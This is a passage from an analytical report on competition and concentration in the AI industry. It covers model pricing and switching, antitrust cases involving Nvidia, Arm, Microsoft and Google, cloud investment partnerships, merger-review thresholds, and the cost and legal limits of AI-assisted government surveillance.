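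Customers who mostly use one model may still be able to switch to another. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter dropped by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. These customers switched models immediately but stayed with Anthropic. They may have stayed because they liked Claude's style or because they had built their software around it, but the usage data can't distinguish between these reasons.

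### Open-weight models are cheaper but less used

Open-weight models limit what a closed developer can charge, because any company with enough chips can download one and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. More than 20 companies competed to run some of them. Yet according to the paper's chart, open-weight models had only about 25% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025, a peak of 45% in August and 25% again in December, although the share was below 30% throughout according to its introduction. Nagle and Yue estimate that closed models receive more than 95% of the revenue.

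Open-weight models' lag in ability explains part of this. Nagle and Yue found that they typically caught up with the best closed models in three to six months, and that the delay was getting shorter. But customers also kept using closed models that were more expensive and worse on benchmarks than an open alternative. Nagle and Yue calculate that switching these customers would have saved the whole market $24.8 billion in 2025, about 70% of its spending. They extrapolated from a platform with 1% of the market, so the dollar figure is very rough.

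If customers stayed because switching was difficult, the closed developers have market power. If they stayed because benchmarks don't measure something they care about, such as reliability or customer support, they were paying for a better product. Small differences in reliability can justify large differences in price. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, released in December 2026, passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% but cost ten times as much. Suppose 100 such tasks cost $1,000 with the Anthropic model and $100 with Ergo. Ergo saves $900 but leaves 20 more failures. If a company spends more than $45 of an engineer's time on each failure, the Anthropic model costs it less overall.

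More companies now seem to find the cheaper models good enough. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor had adopted Chinese open-weight models, The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). That is evidence against strong lock-in. The same chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would protect American developers from some of their cheapest competitors. (Whether it is safe to let anyone download powerful models is a separate question.)

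### Cheap tokens, expensive tasks

The cost of an AI task depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. The OECD points out that AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, can use orders of magnitude more tokens than a chatbot uses for a single answer. If the price per token falls by 80% and a company's new agent uses 20 times as many tokens, each task costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 times as much. The company may be happy to pay more because the agent does work that the chatbot couldn't, but its total bill is higher and it now depends on AI for more of its business.

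Customers also keep moving to better models. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token was fairly stable in 2025, even though every given level of ability became much cheaper. Closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model and often released new versions at the old price. Weighted by usage, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight models. Developers seem to compete more on quality than on price. This competition can be intense, but it favours developers that can afford to release new models frequently.

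Price data also leave out models that aren't on general sale. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place, and Anthropic used an internal model to find the results on lattice cryptography that it published in November 2026. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. Companies often have good reasons to hold a model back, including safety, but customers still waiting for access can't buy the advantage that a competitor with early access has.

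Selective release could also conceal a market tipping toward monopoly. If one developer had an internal model a year ahead of its rivals' and were using it to speed up research, eight companies could still trade places in the public rankings every few months. There is no good evidence that any developer has such a lead, but the rankings can't rule it out because they cover only what developers choose to submit or sell.

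### Losses and who can bear them

OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). On those figures, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

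A monopolist would not normally lose this much money. The losses fit Bertrand competition, in which rivals with similar products undercut each other until the price barely covers the variable cost, leaving nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the model market was already close to this in 2024.

However, they point out that many digital platforms went through years of heavy losses before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors covered the losses because they hoped their company would be one of the survivors. The frequent changes of leader that count as evidence of competition also make it harder for developers to recover their costs, and some may have to leave the market. In the earlier example, a model that sold a billion units over a year had an average cost of $2. If a better model replaces it after three months, it sells 250 million units and its average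 cost is $5.

The AI Now Institute argues that large technology companies are best placed to last because they can absorb short-term losses. Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors. Those investors have kept funding them so far, which is one reason Google doesn't already have a monopoly. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) questions whether that funding will continue. It proposes that the US government take over the two companies if they fail and run them as national laboratories under democratic control. This would prevent a richer company from buying them, but it would also give the government direct control of two of the world's leading AI developers, which civil libertarians in this debate want to avoid.

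Wheeler's *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) warns that a crash like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. American railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. AI could consolidate in a similar way. A developer that can't pay for its computing contracts might have to sell its models and lose its staff, and the likely buyers are companies with income from other businesses.

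But a crash would also hurt the hyperscalers, which are supposed to benefit from it. They have little spare cash, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among their largest tenants. If those tenants stopped paying, the hyperscalers would have empty data centres and their own debts to repay. They would probably have to lower their rents, which would make it cheaper for a new developer to start. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models could also outlast a crash and give others something to build on. A crash would probably leave fewer independent frontier developers, but their ability to raise prices would depend on how cheaply new ones could enter and which takeovers competition authorities allowed.

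### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sorts the possible outcomes by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Where the value goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general uses | Low | Firms with data and expertise in one field |
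| Big AI | No | High | A few large technology companies and developers |

Gahntz says that only the Big AI scenario justifies what investors pay for the frontier developers. The developers' prospects are much weaker in the other three scenarios, but chip and computing companies do well in all four. Premise 2 could therefore be true even if models never become a monopoly, because the lasting advantage might be in chips and data centres.

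The evidence from late 2026 fits Brent Crude AI and Big AI better than the other two, at least at the frontier, because competing there clearly takes a great deal of capital. It is less clear how interchangeable the models are. The leaders' nearly equal benchmark scores point to Brent Crude AI, but customers pay several times more for closed models than for open-weight ones, and many stay with one company, which points to Big AI.

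Jamison (2026), in *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, calls the warning that dominant firms will control AI and stifle innovation "mostly wrong". Large companies may well innovate faster, since they can pay for more experiments. This would matter mainly for premise 5, which compares concentration with the alternatives. Faster innovation wouldn't show that others could compete with these companies, and it may make them harder to catch.

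The economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey examine how a monopoly would harm the public in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (2025). In their model, firms replace workers with AI bought from a supplier that has market power. The result can be what they call a double harm, in which workers lose good jobs and consumers see little of the saving.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. A firm pays workers $100 to do a job that an AI supplier can do at a cost of $20. If several suppliers compete, the price falls to about $20, and competition between the firm and its rivals passes the $80 saving on to consumers. If the workers find other jobs that pay $60, they lose $40, but the public as a whole gains $40. A monopolist could instead charge $95. The firm would still replace the workers to save $5, but consumers would gain at most $5, the workers would still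 lose $40, and the supplier would keep $75. If the supplier is abroad, the country that adopted AI is $35 worse off than before. If the supplier is at home, the country still gains $40 overall, but the supplier gains $75 and everyone else together loses $35, unless the government taxes the profit.

The example depends on the supplier knowing roughly what each customer would pay and having no close competitor. If two suppliers had similar models, they would have to offer the customer more of the saving to win the contract. The fall in prices measured by the OECD suggests customers are not yet facing such a supplier. But the example connects market power to politics, because governments would have to deal with displaced workers at the same time as a supplier with the money to influence government decisions.

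### Telling tipping from lasting rivalry

Several of the most quoted facts about the AI market are consistent with either monopoly or lasting competition. Companies may cut prices and lose money because they expect permanent competition or because they hope to outlast all their rivals. A growing number of small developers is also weak evidence against monopoly if none of them can match the most advanced models.

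The number of months rivals take to match the leading model is a better indicator of whether a lead is self-reinforcing than the gap in benchmark points, which can widen just because every company speeds up. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI keep matching each other within weeks, and open-weight models keep catching up within about half a year, then no company's lead is self-reinforcing. If the delay grows over several generations of models, the leader's advantage probably is reinforcing itself.

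A competitor failing or falling behind would also help show whether the market has tipped. If it has, the remaining leader could raise the price of a finished task, or offer worse terms, and keep its customers. In a competitive market, those customers would leave and other developers would expand to serve them. Large companies' contracts are the best place to look for this, since most of the revenue is there and switching is harder than on OpenRouter. A new closed developer reaching the frontier without a very rich parent company would be strong evidence of lasting rivalry, while a series of exits with no replacements would be evidence against it.

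The most revealing measures of whether AI models are heading for monopoly would be how far each developer's best internal model is ahead of its competitors' best, and how much that model speeds up the developer's research. Outsiders can't calculate either today. Regulators could learn both by requiring developers to report their internal models' test scores and the dates they began using them.

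## How dominant firms can shut out rivals, and what competition authorities have found

A leading company can stay ahead by making a better product or by stopping others from competing, and only the second can break the law. Turnover among the leading AI models doesn't show which is happening, because a company could shut out rivals in chips or cloud computing while model developers kept overtaking each other.

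### What the law forbids

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on dominant firms, forbids *monopolisation*. A plaintiff must prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market, and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. Courts usually expect a market share well above half. If the plaintiff shows that the company's conduct harmed competition, the company can reply that the same conduct also cut costs or improved the product, and the court weighs the harm against the benefits.

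Being large is legal because companies often grow by winning customers, and a law against size would give any company nearing dominance a reason to stop improving. American antitrust law even lets a monopolist charge as much as it likes. The Supreme Court reasoned in 2004 that the hope of monopoly profits attracts companies to risky investments.

European Union law forbids the *abuse of a dominant position*. A company is dominant if it can act largely without regard to its competitors and customers, and EU courts normally presume this once its market share reaches 50%. Dominance is legal there too, but a dominant company has a duty not to weaken competition further, so a loyalty discount that is harmless from a small firm can be illegal from a dominant one. EU law also forbids dominant companies from charging excessive prices, though the European Commission, which enforces the law, rarely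 brings such cases.

Separate rules cover mergers and agreements between competitors. (AI companies have sought an exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.)

Nvidia's share of AI chips, between about 65% and 86% depending on the measure, could meet the American or the European standard. A model developer's share probably couldn't. In November 2025 a US judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's monopolisation case against Meta, because the agency had to show that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the ruling, and by then TikTok and YouTube were competing with it. Monopoly power is even harder to prove among model developers, where the leader changes every few months.

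Intel's treatment of its rival AMD shows how long it can take to punish even a blatant abuse. Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* explains that Intel paid computer makers to cancel or postpone machines that used AMD's processors. It did so between 2002 and 2007. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, lost much of the case in court and imposed a new fine of €376 million in 2023. The EU's General Court cut that to €237 million in December 2025, according to LexBlog. An AI start-up facing similar conduct could be out of business years before the final ruling.

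### Scarce chips, proprietary software and bundles

To shut out rivals, a company needs the ability to deny them something important and an incentive to do so. Refusing to supply a competitor means losing the revenue from that competitor, so it is profitable only if the supplier gains more elsewhere.

When chips are scarce, their maker can reward or punish customers without changing any prices. The US Justice Department has been investigating Nvidia since the Biden administration. The investigation covers the company's acquisitions, investments and sales methods, among other subjects, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials are asking whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Reuters' sources cited by 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*.

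That would be a form of *tying*, in which a company supplies one product on condition that the buyer takes another. Suppose Nvidia charges $10 million for networking equipment and a rival charges $8 million for equipment that is just as good. A cloud company would choose the rival. But if Nvidia's equipment comes with 1,000 extra chips, on which the cloud company expects to make a $5 million profit, the rival has to charge less than $5 million to win the sale. If the rival's equipment costs $6 million to make, it can't charge that little without losing money, so Nvidia could win the sale even if its own equipment costs more to make.

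Some economists would object that Nvidia has nothing to gain from tying, because it can already collect the full value of its chips through their price, and forcing customers to take a second product should reduce what they will pay for the chips. That objection is weaker if Nvidia charges less than the most eager buyers would pay and rations the chips, because earlier delivery is then worth money to buyers that the price doesn't capture. Tying could also benefit Nvidia later by weakening companies that might have helped build a complete alternative to its systems. But the Justice Department has not established that Nvidia did any of this, and many such investigations end without a lawsuit.

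Nvidia's software also makes it hard for customers to switch suppliers. Developers program its chips with CUDA, a set of tools made for Nvidia hardware, and a team with years of CUDA code may have to rewrite and retest much of it to use other chips. France's competition authority warned about the industry's dependence on CUDA in 2024, and its investigation of Nvidia was almost complete in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*). Making popular software isn't an abuse, so a stronger case would need evidence that Nvidia had, for example, obstructed tools for running CUDA programs on other chips. The largest customers can already avoid the problem, as Anthropic does by using Google's and Amazon's chips. AI coding agents should make it cheaper for smaller customers to translate their software.

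A dominant firm can make it harder for rivals to win customers by bundling a second product with one those customers already pay for. Microsoft included its Teams meeting software in its Office packages, so rivals such as Slack had to sell companies a product that seemed to duplicate one they already had. In September 2025 the European Commission accepted Microsoft's promise to offer cheaper packages without Teams and closed the case without finding an infringement.

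Microsoft has since added its AI assistant, Copilot, to household subscriptions, and in Australia it raised the annual price of the personal plan from A$109 to A$159. Australia's competition and consumer authority sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft hid the option of a cheaper plan without Copilot. The case is about misleading customers, but bundling Copilot could also affect competition, since people who have paid for it are less likely to also pay for ChatGPT or Claude.

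### Investments that return as cloud spending

Cloud companies have combined investments in model developers with contracts to supply them. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment by cloud companies that also develop their own AI models. In return, the investors received equity, shares of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services.

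This *circular investment* gives a cloud company an advantage over other investors. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends $8 billion of that on cloud services that cost the company $5 billion to provide. The company earns a $3 billion profit on those services, which reduces the net cost of its stake to $7 billion. A pension fund would pay the full $10 billion for the same stake. The cloud company also reports $8 billion in sales, which can make demand for its services look stronger than it would be without the investment.

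FTC staff thought the partnerships might reduce other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and might make it expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud provider. They also thought the cloud companies could learn confidential details of a competitor's technology and business. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Troutman (2025) notes that Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented from part of the report. Ferguson now chairs the agency.

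Later deals are only partly circular. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Microsoft computing capacity that runs on Nvidia's chips. Even if the two companies invest the full $15 billion, Anthropic has to find at least another $15 billion from its customers or other investors.

### How deals escape review

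A merger normally needs the European Commission's approval if the companies have combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales above €250 million. Lower thresholds apply to some companies that operate in several member states. These thresholds spare authorities from reviewing thousands of small deals, but they work badly when a start-up has important technology and has earned little from it so far.

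Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps customers get more work out of their AI chips, was such a deal. Verdict reported a price of about $700 million, but the Commission found that Run:ai's revenue was negligible and that the deal fell below the EU thresholds. Italy, which can "call in" deals below its own thresholds, examined it and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024.

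Nvidia sued anyway. In September 2024 the EU's highest court had ruled, in a case about the biotech company Illumina, that the Commission can't accept a referral from a country with no power to review the deal itself. The judgment didn't consider discretionary call-in powers like Italy's, and Weil expects Nvidia's case to settle whether such powers are enough for a referral. Norton Rose Fulbright sets out the best argument for Nvidia, that companies can't quickly and easily know whether a country will call in their deal. *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026) reports that judges at a March 2026 hearing asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged Italy's decision in the Italian courts. The General Court is due to rule on 16 December 2026.

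The ruling can't undo the Run:ai purchase, but a win for Nvidia could make it harder for the Commission to stop what it calls killer acquisitions, in which a large company buys a start-up to remove a future competitor. Foo says the Commission examines small deals to prevent such acquisitions. Germany and Austria already have a more predictable rule, which lets them review a deal based on its price if the target does enough business there.

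The United States also looks mainly at price, and companies must generally report acquisitions worth more than about $130 million. But a company can hire a start-up's staff and license its technology without buying the start-up. Nvidia did this with the chip start-up Groq for about $20 billion, nearly 30 times the price of Run:ai. Stan reports that the Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. Two former Groq stockholders are suing Groq's directors, alleging that the directors handed over its technology and engineers without a stockholder vote, according to Law360's *Groq Investors Sue Over Nvidia's $20B 'Reverse Acqui-Hire'*.

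Authorities can treat such a deal as a merger if their law lets them look past its form. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) did this when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection in 2024. It reached different results on three investment partnerships.

| Deal | CMA decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | Reviewed and cleared in 2024 | The hiring and licence counted as a merger, but Inflection was a weak competitor |
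| Amazon–Anthropic | No power to review, 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google–Anthropic | No power to review, 2024 | Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | No power to review, 2025 | Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not moved from influence to control |

In all three partnership cases, the CMA stopped before considering whether the partnership was harmful. Companies still sometimes cite these decisions as evidence that the partnerships are harmless.

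### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The site has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). About $11.9 billion of the price goes to shareholders, and up to $1 billion is for retaining staff.

The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the site to hurt rivals, Stan reports. Nvidia could do this without removing anything from the site, by making models run best on its own chips, ranking those versions first in search results, or using download data to see early which competing chips were gaining customers. It could have a strong incentive to do so even if the site earns little. If Nvidia sold $300 billion of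 chips a year, steering that raised those sales by 0.1% would bring in $300 million.

Users could leave Hugging Face, because developers can upload an open-weight model to several sites and Nvidia can't stop people from getting it elsewhere. Changing the habits of 18 million people and the software that fetches models from Hugging Face automatically would be harder. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to support other companies' chips and clouds. That promise would be more useful if it were part of a binding settlement and also covered search rankings and software support.

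By October 29 the Justice Department had not announced a *second request*, the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger investigation. Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. The Run:ai ruling could affect whether the Commission can also review the deal, because Hugging Face offers much of its product for free and its European sales may be below the thresholds for review.

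If the Commission does get the case, a recent judgment would help it. On 9 September 2026 the General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block the hotel site Booking from buying the flight agency eTraveli, although the two barely competed. Schrepel (2026) explains in *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* that even a gain of a few tenths of a per cent in market share can justify blocking a merger if it helps to preserve a dominant position. Schrepel thinks the ruling applies only in narrow circumstances, and it was still open to appeal. But the ruling fits the concern about Hugging Face, which would add little to Nvidia's share of chip sales but might make it harder for rivals to reduce that share.

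### Arm and the companies that need its designs

Arm licenses the processor designs and instruction sets that Qualcomm, Apple and many others use. In March 2026 it announced plans to design its own processors, which would put it in competition with its customers. The FTC is investigating whether Arm will refuse licences or offer worse ones as it builds up this business, according to Bloomberg's *Arm Is Said to Face US Antitrust Probe Over Chip Technology* (2026). Bloomberg cited people familiar with the investigation, which the FTC has not publicly confirmed.

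Qualcomm complained to the Commission about Arm in 2024, and South Korean officials inspected Arm's Seoul offices in 2025. *Arm Holdings to face US antitrust probe over chip tech* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that Arm calls Qualcomm's claims baseless and a desperate attempt to gain leverage in a commercial dispute. Google and Amazon, which also depend on Arm, welcomed its plans. That is some evidence against foreclosure, although they might be reluctant to criticise a supplier.

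In October 2026 a US jury found that Arm had breached a licensing agreement with Qualcomm and interfered in Qualcomm's business with Meta. It awarded Qualcomm $2, according to Law360's *Qualcomm Secures $2 In License Breach, Interference Trial*. The verdict supports Qualcomm's account of how Arm treated it, but a breach of contract does not in itself amount to monopolisation, and the small award suggests that Qualcomm couldn't prove much of a loss.

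### Cloud customers rarely switch

The strongest official findings on cloud computing come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In July 2025 it concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK cloud spending and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It blamed fees for moving data out, technical differences between clouds, and the higher prices Microsoft charges for running some of its software on competitors' clouds. The CMA found that competition was working badly, but did not find that either company had broken the law.

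A frontier developer that spends billions can negotiate its own terms, so the findings matter more for ordinary businesses. A bank that keeps its records with Microsoft will find it easiest to use the AI models Microsoft offers alongside them. In November 2025 the European Commission opened its own investigations to decide whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should face the stricter duties of the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for "gatekeeper" platforms that businesses need to reach their customers. From January 2027, a separate EU law will ban fees for switching cloud provider.

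### Default search engines and AI agents

Google's conduct in search is the clearest proven case of monopolisation with a direct link to AI. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine. Google spent $26.3 billion on these payments in 2021.

Mehta's remedies, decided in September 2025, cover AI as well as search. Google can't make exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini assistant. It must also share some of its search index and data about users' searches with qualified competitors, which could include AI developers. A later order limited default contracts to one year. But Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or stop paying for default placement, partly because AI companies had already become serious, well-funded challengers. Google appealed in January 2026.

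Default placement could matter more for AI agents than it did for search. A search engine shows several links for the user to choose from, but an agent asked to book a hotel may book one without offering a choice. The company that runs the agent could therefore favour its business partners or charge hotels for being considered, and users would seldom see the alternatives.

An agent also needs access to the apps and devices of other companies, which often have agents of their own. In late 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to exclude rival general-purpose chatbots from its service for businesses. The Commission opened a case that December and told Meta in February 2026 that, in its preliminary view, this was an abuse. Meta then offered rivals paid access in Europe. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon for users. Amazon says it is protecting its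 customers' accounts, but it also earns money from advertisements that an agent would ignore.

EU authorities are in a stronger position on phones and app stores than on most of AI, because the Digital Markets Act already covers these products and the Commission doesn't have to prove an abuse each time. Apple lost a court challenge to the rules for its iOS operating system and App Store in July 2026, according to AFP's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026). The older approach of proving an abuse is much slower. Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine* reports that in the same month the EU's top court confirmed a €4.1 billion fine against Google for abusing its dominance through Android licensing. That ruling came eight years after the Commission's decision.

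### The companies' defences

Cloud companies argue that their investments created competitors. Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, when few others would have risked that much on it, and OpenAI and Anthropic now make models that are often better than their investors' own. It is hard to say that the investments shut these two companies out of the market. The argument is weaker for recent investments, because OpenAI and Anthropic can now raise money from many other sources.

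The companies also say that close partnerships are efficient. Amazon could build its Indiana campus because Anthropic had agreed to use the chips there, and this created an alternative to Nvidia. The Commission may become more receptive to such arguments. Its draft merger guidelines give efficiencies a central place, according to lawyers quoted in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*.

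The third defence, that developers have several suppliers, has become much stronger since the FTC staff's report. OpenAI once depended entirely on Microsoft's cloud, but it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025. Under the April 2026 renegotiation with Microsoft, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence to its models is no longer exclusive. Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and businesses can buy its models through the three largest clouds.

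But having more suppliers doesn't solve the problem of confidential information, and may make it worse. All four suppliers develop competing models, and each can learn something about Anthropic's plans from the capacity Anthropic orders.

Ownership stakes can also weaken competition between companies that remain separate. Suppose Google owns 10% of Anthropic, and a customer worth $100 in profit moves from Gemini to Claude. Google loses $100, but it gets $10 back through its stake and perhaps $20 more from renting Anthropic the chips to serve that customer. It would get nothing back if the customer moved to a developer it neither owned nor supplied, so it has less reason to cut prices to compete with Anthropic than with such a developer.

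The defences also have little bearing on companies without a partnership. OpenAI and Anthropic escaped exclusive terms because they had become some of the largest customers in the world. A new developer lacks that leverage, and may never grow large enough to gain it if its cloud provider gives priority to larger customers or to the provider's own models.

### Separation, equal treatment and interoperability

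The most drastic remedy is to *separate the layers*, for example by barring cloud companies from owning model developers or making their own models. The United States broke up the telephone company AT&T in 1984 partly because it controlled the local lines that its long-distance competitors needed. Separation removes the incentive to favour an in-house product, so a regulator doesn't have to keep watching for favouritism. But a strict rule would force Google to split its chips from Gemini, although designing them together has helped it compete with Nvidia. It would also have stopped Amazon and Google from investing in Anthropic. A ban on new acquisitions in neighbouring layers would have fewer drawbacks and still stop deals like the one for Hugging Face.

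A *non-discrimination duty* requires a supplier to treat outside customers as it treats its own businesses, without changing who owns them. Charging everyone the same price isn't enough. Suppose a cloud company charges $3 an hour for a chip that costs $1 to run. Its own AI division also pays $3, but $2 of that stays in the group, so when there are spare chips the group can sell its AI for less than an outsider can. When chips are scarce, each hour of in-house use costs the group the $3 an outsider would have paid, so the cost advantage disappears, but the group can still decide who gets the chips. A useful duty would therefore have to cover who gets chips first as well as what they pay, and a regulator would need to inspect how suppliers allocate their capacity.

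That regulator would itself have a lot of power. A Supreme Court decision has left the FTC as dependent on the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. A president who could influence which developers got chips might use that influence to reward friends and punish critics. Published rules and appeals to a court would therefore matter more here than in most regulation.

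*Interoperability*, which lets products from different companies work together, is the easiest of the three to justify. Common formats would help businesses move between clouds, and access to phones and apps would let people choose their own agent. This access carries real security risks, since someone could hijack an agent that can read messages and make payments, but Apple, Google and Meta could apply the same security tests to rivals' agents as to their own. Interoperability doesn't fix shortages, though, because a developer that can move its software to any cloud still can't train a model if every cloud is full.

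None of these remedies would necessarily reduce a company's leverage over governments. If Nvidia sold Hugging Face and treated every customer equally, governments would still need its chips. Easier switching would reduce that leverage the most, provided it covered public agencies.

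## Data that can be used for surveillance

Under Premise 3, whoever holds the inputs to AI can use them to act on governments or citizens. One way is by knowing what particular people do, say and plan. Much of the data that AI companies compete for is of little use for this, and governments already hold much of the data that is useful.

### Training data and tracking data

A company's lead in training data is weak evidence of its ability to watch people, because training and surveillance require different data. Developers train a model on text, images and code to make it better at producing them. The data must be varied and of good quality, but it rarely matters whose it is, and a million forum posts are nearly as useful with the names removed. Surveillance requires the name, or a device number that leads to one, and a single record can be enough. A record of one senator's phone movements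 could be very valuable to a blackmailer, even though it would add almost nothing to a model's training.

Training data can still concentrate power in other ways. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Most of its value then goes to whoever can gather and process it on a large scale. This argument is mainly about money and would hold even if nobody used the data for surveillance.

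When data identifies people, it also matters who owns it, who processes it and who may query it. For example, a tax agency owns the tax returns, a contractor's software may store and link them, and an investigator searches them for a person's name. The investigator has the most immediate power over that person, even without owning any of the data.

American courts have begun to treat searching stored communications as a separate step from collecting them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) describes a case about Section 702, the law under which US intelligence agencies collect foreign targets' communications from American companies, including their messages with Americans. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the stored messages raises its own constitutional question, even if the agencies collected them lawfully. In 2025 a district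 judge held that searching them for information about an American requires a warrant, though the court that supervises Section 702 has taken a different view.

### The cost of reading and linking records

Most of the records that worry civil libertarians existed before modern AI, but AI makes them easier to read and link. Older software could match two databases that both used Social Security numbers, but it struggled with case notes, emails and misspelled addresses. A language model can process all of these and estimate whether they concern the same person. Vincent and colleagues call the difficulty of extracting insights from information a friction, and they expect AI to reduce it for everyone.

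Suppose an agency has a file of 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, on each of 10 million people. Reading every file once means processing 200 billion tokens. This would cost $100,000 at $0.50 per million tokens, the price Google charged for input to its Gemini 3 Flash model on release in December 2025. If analysts paid $50 an hour spent ten minutes on each file, the work would cost about $83 million and occupy more than 800 of them full-time for a year. Ten minutes is only enough to skim 15,000 words, and an hour per file would cost $500 million. If AI prices kept falling by about half each year, the rate the OECD measured, the AI's reading would cost about $50,000 by December 2026.

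The $100,000 covers only reading the files. Having the model write a 200-token summary of each one would add about $6,000 at Gemini 3 Flash's output price of $3 per million tokens. The data could cost far more, for example $10 million if the agency had to buy it at $1 per person. The agency would also have to store the files, keep them up to date and pay to have them read again for each new question the summaries didn't answer.

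Handling the model's errors would probably cost more than the reading. Suppose 1,000 of the 10 million people are planning a serious crime, and the model classifies 99% of both the guilty and the innocent correctly. It would flag 990 guilty people and about 100,000 innocent ones, so only about 1% of those flagged would be guilty. Having analysts spend an hour checking each person flagged would cost about $5 million, which is fifty times as much as the reading but still a small fraction of $83 million. Errors also restrain a government less if it wants to frighten its critics than if it has to convince a judge, because being investigated can frighten innocent people too.

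In *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (2026), the legal scholar Faiza Patel warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. Her warning supports the worry that the expense of surveillance no longer protects people whom the law leaves exposed. It gives less support to the claim that *concentration* in AI creates this power, because the scarce things are the records and the authority to search them. An agency that had both could analyze the records with an open-weight model on its own machines, and no developer could stop it.

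### What American law allows

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main general limit on what federal agencies do with records they already have. It followed the Watergate scandal and public outcry over 1960s proposals for a national data centre. The act covers records that an agency looks up by a person's name or number. An agency can't disclose such a record, even to another agency, without the person's written consent, unless one of 12 exceptions applies.

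One exception lets an agency's own officials see records they need for their duties. Another allows a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must publish notice of any new use and give the public at least 30 days to comment. Since 1988, agencies have also needed a written agreement before they match records by computer.

These rules may delay the creation of a central database rather than prevent it. Brookings' *Privacy under siege* (2025) points out that "compatible" is vague. An agency could set up a new system for preventing fraud, and other agencies could publish notices saying that sharing their records with it is a routine use. A court challenge might fail if every agency had followed the procedure.

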